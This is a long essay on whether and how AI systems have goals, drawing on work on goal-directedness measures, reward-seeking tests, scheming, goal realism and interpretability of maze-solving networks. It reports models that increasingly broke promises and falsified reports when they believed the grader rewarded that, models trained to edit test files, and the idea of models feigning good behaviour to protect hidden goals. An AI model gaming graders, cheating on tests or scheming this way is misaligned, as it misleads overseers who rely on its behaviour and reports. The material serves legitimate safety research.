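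Partial failures are harder to interpret. If the assistant charges one customer in five twice, it may be trying to charge each customer once and making mistakes, or it may have another goal, such as finishing quickly. Both hypotheses could fit the record equally well but predict different behaviour if the assistant had more time. If the double charges disappear with more time, that favours the hypothesis that they were mistakes. The observer still has to assume that the extra time didn't change the goal, but this is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

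### Missing cheese and the grain of a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with some odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders about, and every behaviour scores 0, which is both the lowest and the highest score available. If the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, nobody can tell whether it was trying to get there. A stone that can't move behaves the same whether or not it craves cheese.

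A score of 0 here seems best understood as a lack of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score need not mean that a system has no goal. The working definition also concerns what a system would do in varied circumstances, so an observer can put cheese back in the grid and see what the mouse does. The stone shows no tendency to seek cheese under any such change, so there is no reason to ascribe that goal to it.

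A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether cream cheese would do. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For the shop's assistant, "charge each order once" and "charge each order once unless the customer is a business" may both fit every order so far, and one can keep adding such conditions without end.

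Each added condition makes a difference in some possible case, and an observer can test the ones that matter. For example, the owner can create a test order from a business and count the resulting charges. No finite set of tests will exclude every alternative, but the same is true of any general claim about the world, such as a claim about which chemicals dissolve in water. Dennett's bettors also suggest that the observer needn't always settle the matter, because a coarse goal can predict well enough for some purposes even if others justify the extra effort of using a finer one.

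Some alternatives concern steps on the way to the goal rather than finer detail. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, its highest score for goals about that result is at least as high as for goals about the outcome. If the finished code is the only link between the assistant's choices and the charges, the assistant will look at least as directed towards certain code as towards single charges. To show that the code is only a means, the owner would have to provide another way to prevent double charges, such as a setting at the payment company.

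Questions like these are part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case against any objective measure of goal-directedness. They also describe two mice that respond to each other, which raises further problems for groups. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice of outcomes, actions and possible goals affects the score, but once someone has made those choices, the score doesn't depend on taste. A train's speed also has to be measured relative to something, and a passenger who says the train is going 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track can still be wrong. A researcher who reports a goal should therefore say which alternatives she compared it with.

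### Inability and lack of a goal

A system can fail to produce an outcome because it isn't aiming at it or because it lacks the ability. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may have little interest in cheese or a poor sense of smell, and its MEG is 0.19 in either case. Comparing two language models on the same task has the same weakness, since the more capable one will tend to appear more goal-directed.

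Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, they first estimate a model's abilities in controlled tasks and work out the best it could do with those abilities. They then compare this with what it does on the whole job. Suppose the assistant reads payment logs correctly 80% of the time when that is its only task, and writes correct code 75% of the time when it is told what the logs show. If these abilities are independent, the best it could do on the whole job is

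$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60.$$

If the model succeeds on 57% of whole jobs, it is using nearly all of its ability. If it succeeds on 30%, it is using about half, and the owner has some reason to think that it isn't fully aiming at single charges. A more capable model that also succeeds on 57% might be using much less of its ability.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this method could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, since something without the relevant ability can do very little even at its best. But the method depends on measuring the abilities correctly. A model that holds back in the separate tests would seem less able than it is, and so more devoted to the job. A long job may also need an ability that no short test measures, such as keeping track of earlier results, and a model without it would seem less devoted than it is.

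### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Even a fully capable system's behaviour can fit two goals equally well. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training raises the score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims at the intended behaviour acts just like one that aims at whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

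The researchers trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim about what graders or other parties prefer as a known fact. About 4,600 documents supported each claim. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement, or recognise a test and respond to that. None of the documents show an AI system acting on the preferences, so a model couldn't imitate behaviour it had read about.

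The researchers began with coding style choices that have no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Teaching a model only that the grader prefers double quotes would prove little, because the model might infer that users prefer them too. So the researchers trained one copy of each model on the claims that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and a second copy on the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

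Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the rival party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is the gap between the two copies,

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\, r = \log \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Using the logit, or log-odds, keeps the measure useful when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. The rivals were users; OpenAI's leadership, which represented the developer; and an invented European law, which the researchers expected to have little influence.

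To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please graders, users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and training moved it towards users without fully reversing the preference.

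The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the later models hadn't just become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

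Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
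| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary test with a grader that rewards honesty would have made the late model look better. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

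The researchers also tried two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

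These results are good evidence about what the tested o3 snapshots were aiming at in short coding tasks. But they come from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A small gap on another model would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task. In the comments on an online post of the same title, one of the researchers expects the method to work less well on future models, which may notice that the documents are false.

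The experiment doesn't show why a model wants to satisfy its grader. One model might want approval for its own sake, while another might want it only to prevent its developers from changing some other goal. Both would follow the grader's preferences in all of these tests. Testing them under two further beliefs could distinguish them, for example that the grader's scores still change the model and that they no longer do. A model that wants approval for its own sake should behave the same under both beliefs, while a model protecting another goal should stop trying to please the grader when it believes the scores have no effect.

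## Whether a goal must be a separate part of the network

Højmark and colleagues inferred a model's goal by changing what the model believed, but many researchers would rather look for the goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard note that this approach assumes goals correspond to distinct, measurable states of the model. Since the weights and activations of a large network each serve many purposes, it isn't obvious that any part of the network is the goal of charging customers once, separate from everything else the network has learned about payments.

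### What representationalists require

Representationalism is the view that a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. The state must have the right content, which here means it is about single charges rather than payments in general. It must also affect what the system does, so a pattern that accompanies careful code doesn't count if no later step uses it. Finally, we must be able to cite the state as the cause of one action and not of another.

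Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two principles that philosophers use to work out a state's content. One is based on information. For example, certain neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. The other is based on use, meaning what the state leads the system to do. A goal's content has to be worked out mainly from use. The single charges are still in the future when the assistant plans its code, so they can't cause the state. And a state that reliably accompanied single charges might just as well be a belief that they had already happened.

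*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) illustrates the condition about causes with an example. Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to make her go. In everyday psychology, it's possible that only the wish to talk caused her to go.

A second Alice might have the same two desires but act on the wish to send email, with the wish to talk as a backup. Each woman goes to the office if she has at least one of the desires and stays at home if she has neither, so removing the desires one at a time doesn't distinguish them. An interpretationist could look for subtler differences, such as which errand each woman does first, but if there were none, he would have to conclude there is no fact about which desire each woman acted on. A representationalist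 can say there is such a fact, and that it concerns what happened inside her head.

### The argument from distributed networks

Ramsey and colleagues argued that in some networks there are no facts of this kind. They wrote mainly about beliefs but thought that the argument applied equally to desires. It goes roughly like this:

1. Everyday psychology explains actions by beliefs and desires, which it takes to be discrete states with contents, each of which can be active on one occasion and inactive on another.
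2. A network that stores all its information across all its weights has no such states.
3. If the best theory of the mind has nothing sufficiently like the states that everyday psychology describes, those states don't exist.
4. So if minds are networks of this kind, there are no beliefs or desires.

Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether minds are such networks. The third premise needs the word "sufficiently" because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, doesn't exist, because nothing in the later theory is enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no rule separates the two kinds of case, so the decision is a judgement call.

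To support the second premise, they built a network small enough to inspect, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights, plus five adjustable constants called biases. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), each coded as a string of ones and zeros. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two statements that weren't in its training data, that cats have legs (true) and that cats have scales (false).

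In an older kind of model, each fact has its own node in a diagram, and a researcher can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else. The small network has no such node. Many of its 73 numbers contribute to every answer, and each number contributes to many answers. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the extra belief. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored fact played a part in a particular answer.

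They also raised a problem like Kim's about jade. One could train any number of networks to classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but they would have nothing useful in common at the level of weights and units.

Suppose the assistant replaces the shop's resend step with a check of the payment record. The change prevents double charges and also makes the code pass its tests. If the assistant's network is like the small one, there is no fact about which of these two goals led to the change. A developer who wanted to remove the goal of passing tests and keep the goal of preventing double charges would then have no separate goal to remove.

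### Hidden states and passing states

Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument that uses such networks to conclude that there are no beliefs or desires. Some early critics doubted that anyone could train a network on even a few thousand statements. That objection no longer holds now that large language models exist, so for AI systems the argument is now about real machines.

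Other critics suggested that the discrete states exist but are hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code of this sort would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

Researchers have since found something partly like it. Chalmers describes work from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who traced a language model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to a middle layer. Changing that layer made the model put the tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit evidently changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is, though it was far more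 selective than the small network would suggest.

Another suggestion was to identify a belief with a pattern of activations instead of a set of weights. In the small network, "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern over the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last longer than activations do. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a pattern of activations exists only while the network processes the input. A person also holds many beliefs at once, while a network has only one pattern at a time.

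This objection is weaker for the goals of language models. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment and which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. The assistant's goal for this particular shop began with the owner's request and only has to last until the job is done, and the KV cache carries information forward for that long. One list of activations can also contain many features at once. But a general tendency to please graders must depend on the weights, because the model has it before any conversation starts.

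Ramsey and colleagues argue that treating a lasting belief as a disposition to produce a certain pattern doesn't provide the separate causes that everyday psychology requires. When the network answers one question, the same weights also contain its dispositions to answer other questions, and nothing seems to make it true that one of those dispositions contributed to the answer and another didn't.

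A small calculation shows how activations could supply the missing fact. Suppose two of the assistant's activations carry two features. The direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for avoiding double charges and (0.8, −0.6) for passing the tests. If the first feature has a value of 5 and the second a value of 2, the activations are

$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 2\,(0.8,\,-0.6) = (4.6,\,2.8).$$

Suppose the network then scores the option "check the payment record" using the weights 0.6 and 0.8:

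$$0.6 \times 4.6 + 0.8 \times 2.8 = 5.$$

Setting the feature for passing tests to zero would leave the score at 5, while setting the other feature to zero would reduce it to 0. Both goals were present, and both were spread over the same two numbers, but only one contributed to the choice. Everyday psychology describes Alice's case the same way. If the weights had been 1 and 0, the features would have contributed 3 and 1.6, so both goals would have contributed to the choice.

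In real networks, some steps are non-linear, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, and there may be no unique way to divide their combined effect between them. Even so, the example shows that a goal can be causally separate without being a physically separate part of the network, and that causal separation can be a matter of degree. It doesn't show that language models have goal features like these.

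### Whether everyday psychology needs discrete states

A different reply rejects the first premise. People explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before they knew anything about the brain, and those explanations don't seem to depend on how the brain stores information. William Lycan thinks "belief" may refer to an inner state that has only a few of the properties people usually ascribe to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues answer that, by this reasoning, too many things would count as existing. Phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, would exist and turn out to be oxygen.

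Comparing goals to phlogiston seems unfair. Chemists stopped using phlogiston to explain burning because oxygen explained it better. An account of a network's weights and activations can predict its next action more accurately than ascribing goals to it can. But Chalmers points out that such an account may be too complicated for people to follow, may miss generalisations and doesn't give the system's reasons. He therefore thinks that a network can have attitudes like beliefs and desires even if its architecture isn't built around them.

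A drawback of giving up discrete states is that sometimes there will be no answer to which goal produced an action. How much this matters depends on whether the goals would ever lead to different behaviour. Developers can learn a great deal by separating the two goals if the assistant would abandon careful payment code as soon as the tests stopped checking for it, but they have no practical need to do so if it would act identically in every possible situation.

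### The goal slot

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) observes in *Scheming AIs* that some discussions of scheming treat a model as if it had a "goal slot" that is cleanly separable from a "goal-achieving engine". The engine includes the model's picture of the world and its ability to plan, and the slot contains the outcome it plans for.

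A participant in the later debate sketched a simple design that works this way. For each possible action $a$, the system predicts the results as a list of numbers, $P(a)$. The slot contains another list, $g$, which gives the importance of each result. The system chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; g \cdot P(a).$$

Suppose the system predicts two results for each option, the number of customers out of ten who pay only once and the number of tests out of ten that the code passes. It predicts (10, 6) for checking the payment record and (3, 10) for writing code that recognises the tests and gives the expected answers. It checks the record if $g$ is (1, 0) and games the tests if $g$ is (0, 1). Changing these two numbers redirects the whole system without changing how skilful it is.

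In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report that he also published separately, Carlsmith calls a system clean if its goal is a separate part of the network. In a messy system, particular situations trigger a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between. People can often do a decent job of a new task just from hearing it described, which suggests a planning ability that works for many goals. But they also take a cookie without deciding to as they pass the jar, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market.

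Goals and abilities can be mixed together in a network that has no separate part for its goals. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because the compassion that gives him his goal also distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals. If a system's goal were held in a separate part, its reason for doing a job wouldn't affect how well it did the job.

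The difference also matters for training, which changes a network's weights in many tiny steps. If the network has a slot, a small change to it might give the existing engine a new goal. In a messy network, a new goal might require changes to habits of attention and many separate heuristics. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him care mostly about the distant future. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another section of his report, discusses the idea that once a model's goal leads to high reward, training improves only the engine and leaves the goal unchanged. He notes that this idea makes most sense if the goal and the engine are separable.

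### Belrose and Pope against goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the argument that scheming is likely because a much wider range of goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well sincerely. They reply that, by similar counting, networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, since far more functions do that than generalise correctly. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit additions learns to solve others.

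They think counting goals might still seem legitimate to someone who accepts goal realism, their term for the view that a system's goals come first and explain the rest of its behaviour. On the opposing view, goal reductionism, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. This is close to interpretationism, and they count Dennett among its supporters. Goal realism goes further than representationalism, since an internal state could represent an outcome and guide behaviour without being the starting point for everything else.

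They argue in part that keeping goals separable makes a system less efficient. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from parts trained separately. They cite Beren Millidge, who argues that an engine able to pursue any goal has to keep information its present goal doesn't need, and can't use the shortcuts a specialised system can.

One reply is that training a system as a whole can still produce separate parts, just as evolution selects whole organisms that have hearts and livers. The same commenter argued that training may favour general-purpose search, the ability to solve many kinds of problem by looking for actions that lead to a given result, because it compresses what a network has to store. For example, a system with a separate rule for each of 1,000 situations under each of ten goals needs 10,000 rules. A system that instead stores 1,000 facts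 about how situations respond to actions, a list of ten goals and one search procedure needs little more than a tenth as many entries.

The saving grows with the number of goals, but search takes time, and a system that only ever has one goal saves nothing. The commenter admitted that nobody understood search or the biases of training well enough for a formal proof, and doubted that the architectures of the time favoured search inside the network. The other side answered that much talk of internal search was incoherent, and that any kind of search that training did favour would be harmless.

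Carlsmith's account suggests when each side is likely to be right. A system is more likely to plan explicitly if it is under pressure to adapt to many environments, and to use local heuristics if it is under pressure to act quickly in a few. Language models that take on varied jobs from a written description must have abilities that serve many goals. The request works somewhat like a slot for the goal, because a different request redirects the same abilities. The comparison is imperfect because the framing around the request also affects the outcome, as Liu and colleagues found.

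### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective that doesn't match what the system as a whole tends to do. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for $N$ plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, so its inner objective seems to be avoiding lawsuits.

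With a small $N$, the planner chooses a reasonable operation from a few reasonable proposals. With a very large $N$, it finds odd plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Suppose one proposal in a million is of this kind. The chance that at least one is on the list is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N,$$

which is about 0.001% for ten proposals and 99.995% for ten million. More search makes the planner better at getting low scores and worse at running a hospital. Nor would it plot to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery, because such a plan isn't what the classifier scores as safest.

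The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the label a programmer gives to one of its parts. It is weaker evidence that inner objectives are irrelevant. The planner reliably chooses plans with low scores, and anyone who knew how the classifier worked could predict the planner's strange choices. A representationalist can say that the state guides behaviour but that its content is something like "resembles past plans that led to no lawsuit".

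A commenter on the essay suggested that evolution and training would tend to make an inner objective roughly match something real in the environment. Further training on results would have that effect here, since patients who never get their operations also sue. It is unclear how closely the two would match in unfamiliar cases.

### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope's remaining argument is about the exact content of goals. Fodor described a frog that snaps at flies in a world where the small black dots in the air are usually flies. Snapping at dots gets the frog as many flies as snapping at flies does, so it is unclear which the frog is aiming at. This is called the disjunction problem because the content could also be "a fly or a black dot". Fodor thought natural selection couldn't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots, and he took this as an objection to the theory of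 natural selection.

Developers face the same difficulty if the code that passes their tests is also the code that works. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that Fodor's mistake was to assume an inner goal with a perfectly definite content. They think contents are always fuzzy, because people abstract them from regularities in behaviour. On this view, evolution and training only need to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

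Critics replied that those situations may change. One pointed to South Korea, where fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman, although evolution had selected people's ancestors for having descendants. Another discussed an experiment in which a program learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program went right anyway. But placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training games corrected this.

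The game suggests that both sides are partly right. "Towards the coin" and "towards the right" are different tendencies, and the program had one of them before anyone tested it. But this doesn't show that the program had a goal precise enough to determine whether a picture of a coin would count. Modest variety in training changed which tendency the program learned, which supports Belrose and Pope's optimism about cases where developers can vary the relevant feature.

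### Whether behaviour comes before goals

Carlsmith's main reply is that explicit goals sometimes explain behaviour in ways goal reductionism may not capture. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, represents being there as his goal, and sees that the flight will achieve it. The representation explains why a person in his position would consider a train if the flights were full, and would drop both plans if the trip became pointless. Merely classifying these actions as New York-directed doesn't explain how they are connected.

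Belrose and Pope argue that goals supervene on behaviour, because an agent's goal can't change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. This, they say, usually indicates that behaviour is the more basic of the two. The inference is weak, as a thermostat shows. Changing its setting always changes what it would do at some temperature, but the setting still explains why the heating comes on. One commenter pointed out that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to mechanisms inside the system.

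The two views are closer than their names suggest. Belrose has called goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour in some domains, but told a critic of the essay that it wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Carlsmith thinks confusion about goal-directedness may be one of the main ways the whole discussion of AI safety has gone wrong. The remaining dispute is whether a goal that fits a model's behaviour in familiar situations will also predict its behaviour in new ones. There would be reason to expect this if a separable state guided the model's planning, and reason to doubt it if the behaviour came from a loose collection of heuristics.

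### Goals that depend on context

Between a single slot and no goals at all, a network might have several goals whose influence depends on the situation. Let $G_i(a)$ be how well action $a$ serves goal $i$, and let $w_i(c)$ be the weight of that goal in context $c$. The system prefers actions with a high value of

$$\sum_i w_i(c)\, G_i(a).$$

Suppose careful payment code scores 1 for charging customers only once and 0.4 for passing tests, while code that games the tests scores 0 for single charges and 1 for passing tests. When the assistant sees the shop's payment logs, it gives single charges a weight of 0.9 and passing tests a weight of 0.1, so careful code scores higher, by 0.94 to 0.10. When it sees only a list of failed tests, the weights are 0.2 for single charges and 0.8 for passing tests, and gaming the tests scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.52. An observer who had seen only one of these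 contexts would ascribe the wrong goal to the assistant in the other.

On the working definition, the assistant has each goal over a limited range of circumstances. Attributing a goal in this sense means less than calling someone honest or ambitious usually does, but it is still a prediction that can turn out false. The goal is real in that range if the assistant finds new ways to prevent double charges whenever it can see payment logs, but the assistant had only a heuristic if it stops preventing them as soon as a log has a different format.

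The mixture might not be permanent. Carlsmith describes a model that starts with a jumble of heuristics and feelings in favour of collecting gold coins, later reflects on them, and decides that it really wants as many coins as possible for all time. Some people have come to care about the distant future by reflecting on their values similarly. Carlsmith doubts that this is strong evidence about AI systems, since many people never reflect like this, and many who do still choose to focus on the short term.

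Another middle position is that goals are real but vague. There is no exact number of trees at which a wood becomes a forest, but a forest can still explain why a road bends. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the assistant aims at "one charge per order" or "no customer pays twice for the same goods", even though it clearly doesn't aim at collecting as much money as possible. Chalmers mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's notion of in-between believing, which could extend to wanting. It covers people whose judgements vary with the situation, so that it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say they hold the belief.

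### Reading goals off a network

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would help to settle such cases. It aims to explain a network in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a payment went through or wanting each order charged once. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he allows a broad sense of "attitude" in which even a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees.

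The programme descends from a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers starts instead from computational facts, such as the network's structure, weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. He doesn't list which chips ran the computation. The environment may matter, though, because whether a state is about the shop's real customers could depend on its connections to them.

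Finding the concepts that make up a goal isn't enough to show that the network has that goal. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even finding a complete proposition doesn't show what attitude the network has toward it. A network that represents a customer being charged twice may believe that this has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

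The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects this to take decades, and finds that the existing methods each supply only part of what it needs:

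| Method | What it provides | What it lacks for finding goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, as in the Eiffel Tower work | Evidence that certain activations affect an answer | Tests one chosen fact at a time, and so far only belief-like states |
| Probes, which are classifiers trained to read a fact from activations | Whole propositions, such as which tile is on a square in a board game | Needs examples where researchers already know the right answer |
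| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once | Many features that nobody had to choose in advance | Mostly finds concepts, and doesn't clearly mark attitudes |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out | Complete sentences, sometimes including goals | May be incomplete or misreport what the network does |

When interpreting the features that sparse autoencoders find, it is easy to mistake something else for a goal. One study of an Anthropic model found a feature that was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that the model might have had the goal of flattering them, but the feature might instead have marked a trait, and a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking about flattery.

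To tell a goal from a belief, a researcher would have to look at how the network uses the state. Chalmers relies on the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the assistant's activations that seems to stand for "each order is charged once", and strengthens it while the assistant is working. The assistant should conclude that the job is done and stop if the direction encodes a belief, but try harder if it encodes a goal. The researcher could then change what the assistant believes about how payments fail, and see whether the same state leads it to write different code.

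A probe for goals would also need examples in which researchers already know the model's goal. For beliefs, they can often check the facts, such as the position on a game board, but no outside fact shows what a model's goal is. Researchers can instead train models to have chosen goals, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their method. A probe fitted to such models might detect only the effects of that special training, so researchers would still need to show that it works on models that acquired their goals in some other way.

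## What experiments have found inside trained networks

In most experiments, researchers look inside networks for something simpler than the goal of charging each order once, such as the location of a target in a maze, the route a network is about to take, or the word that will end a line of verse. Nearly all of these experiments use some mixture of three methods.

### Probing, resampling and steering

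A probe is a classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum like the one that gave the value 7 for the activations (5, 5) in the two-chip example. A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the example where only the feature for avoiding double charges affected the assistant's choice, a probe could have read the idle feature for passing tests just as accurately. A flexible probe may also compute the fact instead of reading it, as the unrestricted mappings did, so researchers often train a second probe on the raw input for comparison.

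Resampling, also known as activation patching, tests whether the network uses the information. As in the tests of causal abstraction, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. If the output changes, the copied activations affect it. If it doesn't, they may still matter, because another part of the network may carry the same information. To find out what the activations carry, researchers need a control in which the two inputs agree on the fact in question but differ in other ways.

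Steering adds something to the activations $x$. Researchers often take the average activations on two kinds of input, A and B, and add a multiple $c$ of the difference:

$$x' = x + c\,(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B).$$

If the difference is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 2, the activations (5, 5) become (6.2, 6.6), and the feature's value rises from 7 to 9. If behaviour then changes as predicted, the researchers have found a way to control it, but this may not be what normally controls it, since a large $c$ can push the network into states that it never enters by itself.

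### A network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights, far fewer than a language model. At each step, it receives an image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. During training, it received a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five area in the top right corner.

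When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right corner in others. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for an outcome its developers didn't intend. Another case is the game in which a program ran to the right instead of to the coin.

Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from where the routes split to the cheese, both in a straight line and in steps.

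The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps matter for reaching the cheese. The network seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in the image. Which of its two goals it pursues therefore depends partly on context, as in the weighted mixture of goals described earlier.

### Eleven maps of the cheese

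About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. Each grid, or channel, works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found eleven with high values where the cheese was.

They then copied the eleven channels from one maze into another and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they carry other information too.

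When the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It was harder to redirect the network to places far from its usual path to the corner, and sometimes the edit did not redirect it at all, just as the network sometimes does not go to real cheese.

To measure their control, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the network's typical probability, per step, of moving straight towards a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. For a ten-step route with the same probability at every step, the chance of making no wrong move would be

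$$0.647^{10} \approx 1.3\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.695^{10} \approx 2.6\%.$$

Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

### What redundancy means for removing a goal

In the two-chip example, each chip held part of a feature, and neither part meant anything alone. The maze network has something more like copies, since each of the eleven channels has its own map. Copies are harder to detect by deletion. Suppose two channels each give a value of 5 for cheese on the left, and the network goes by the larger value:

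$$\max(5, 5) = 5, \qquad \max(0, 5) = 5, \qquad \max(0, 0) = 0.$$

Deleting either channel changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A developer who wanted to stop the network from seeking cheese would have the same trouble. If she wiped the eleven channels, the network would probably still seek the cheese sometimes, because of the mechanisms nobody has found. She would need to test the edited network in many kinds of maze before concluding that the goal was gone.

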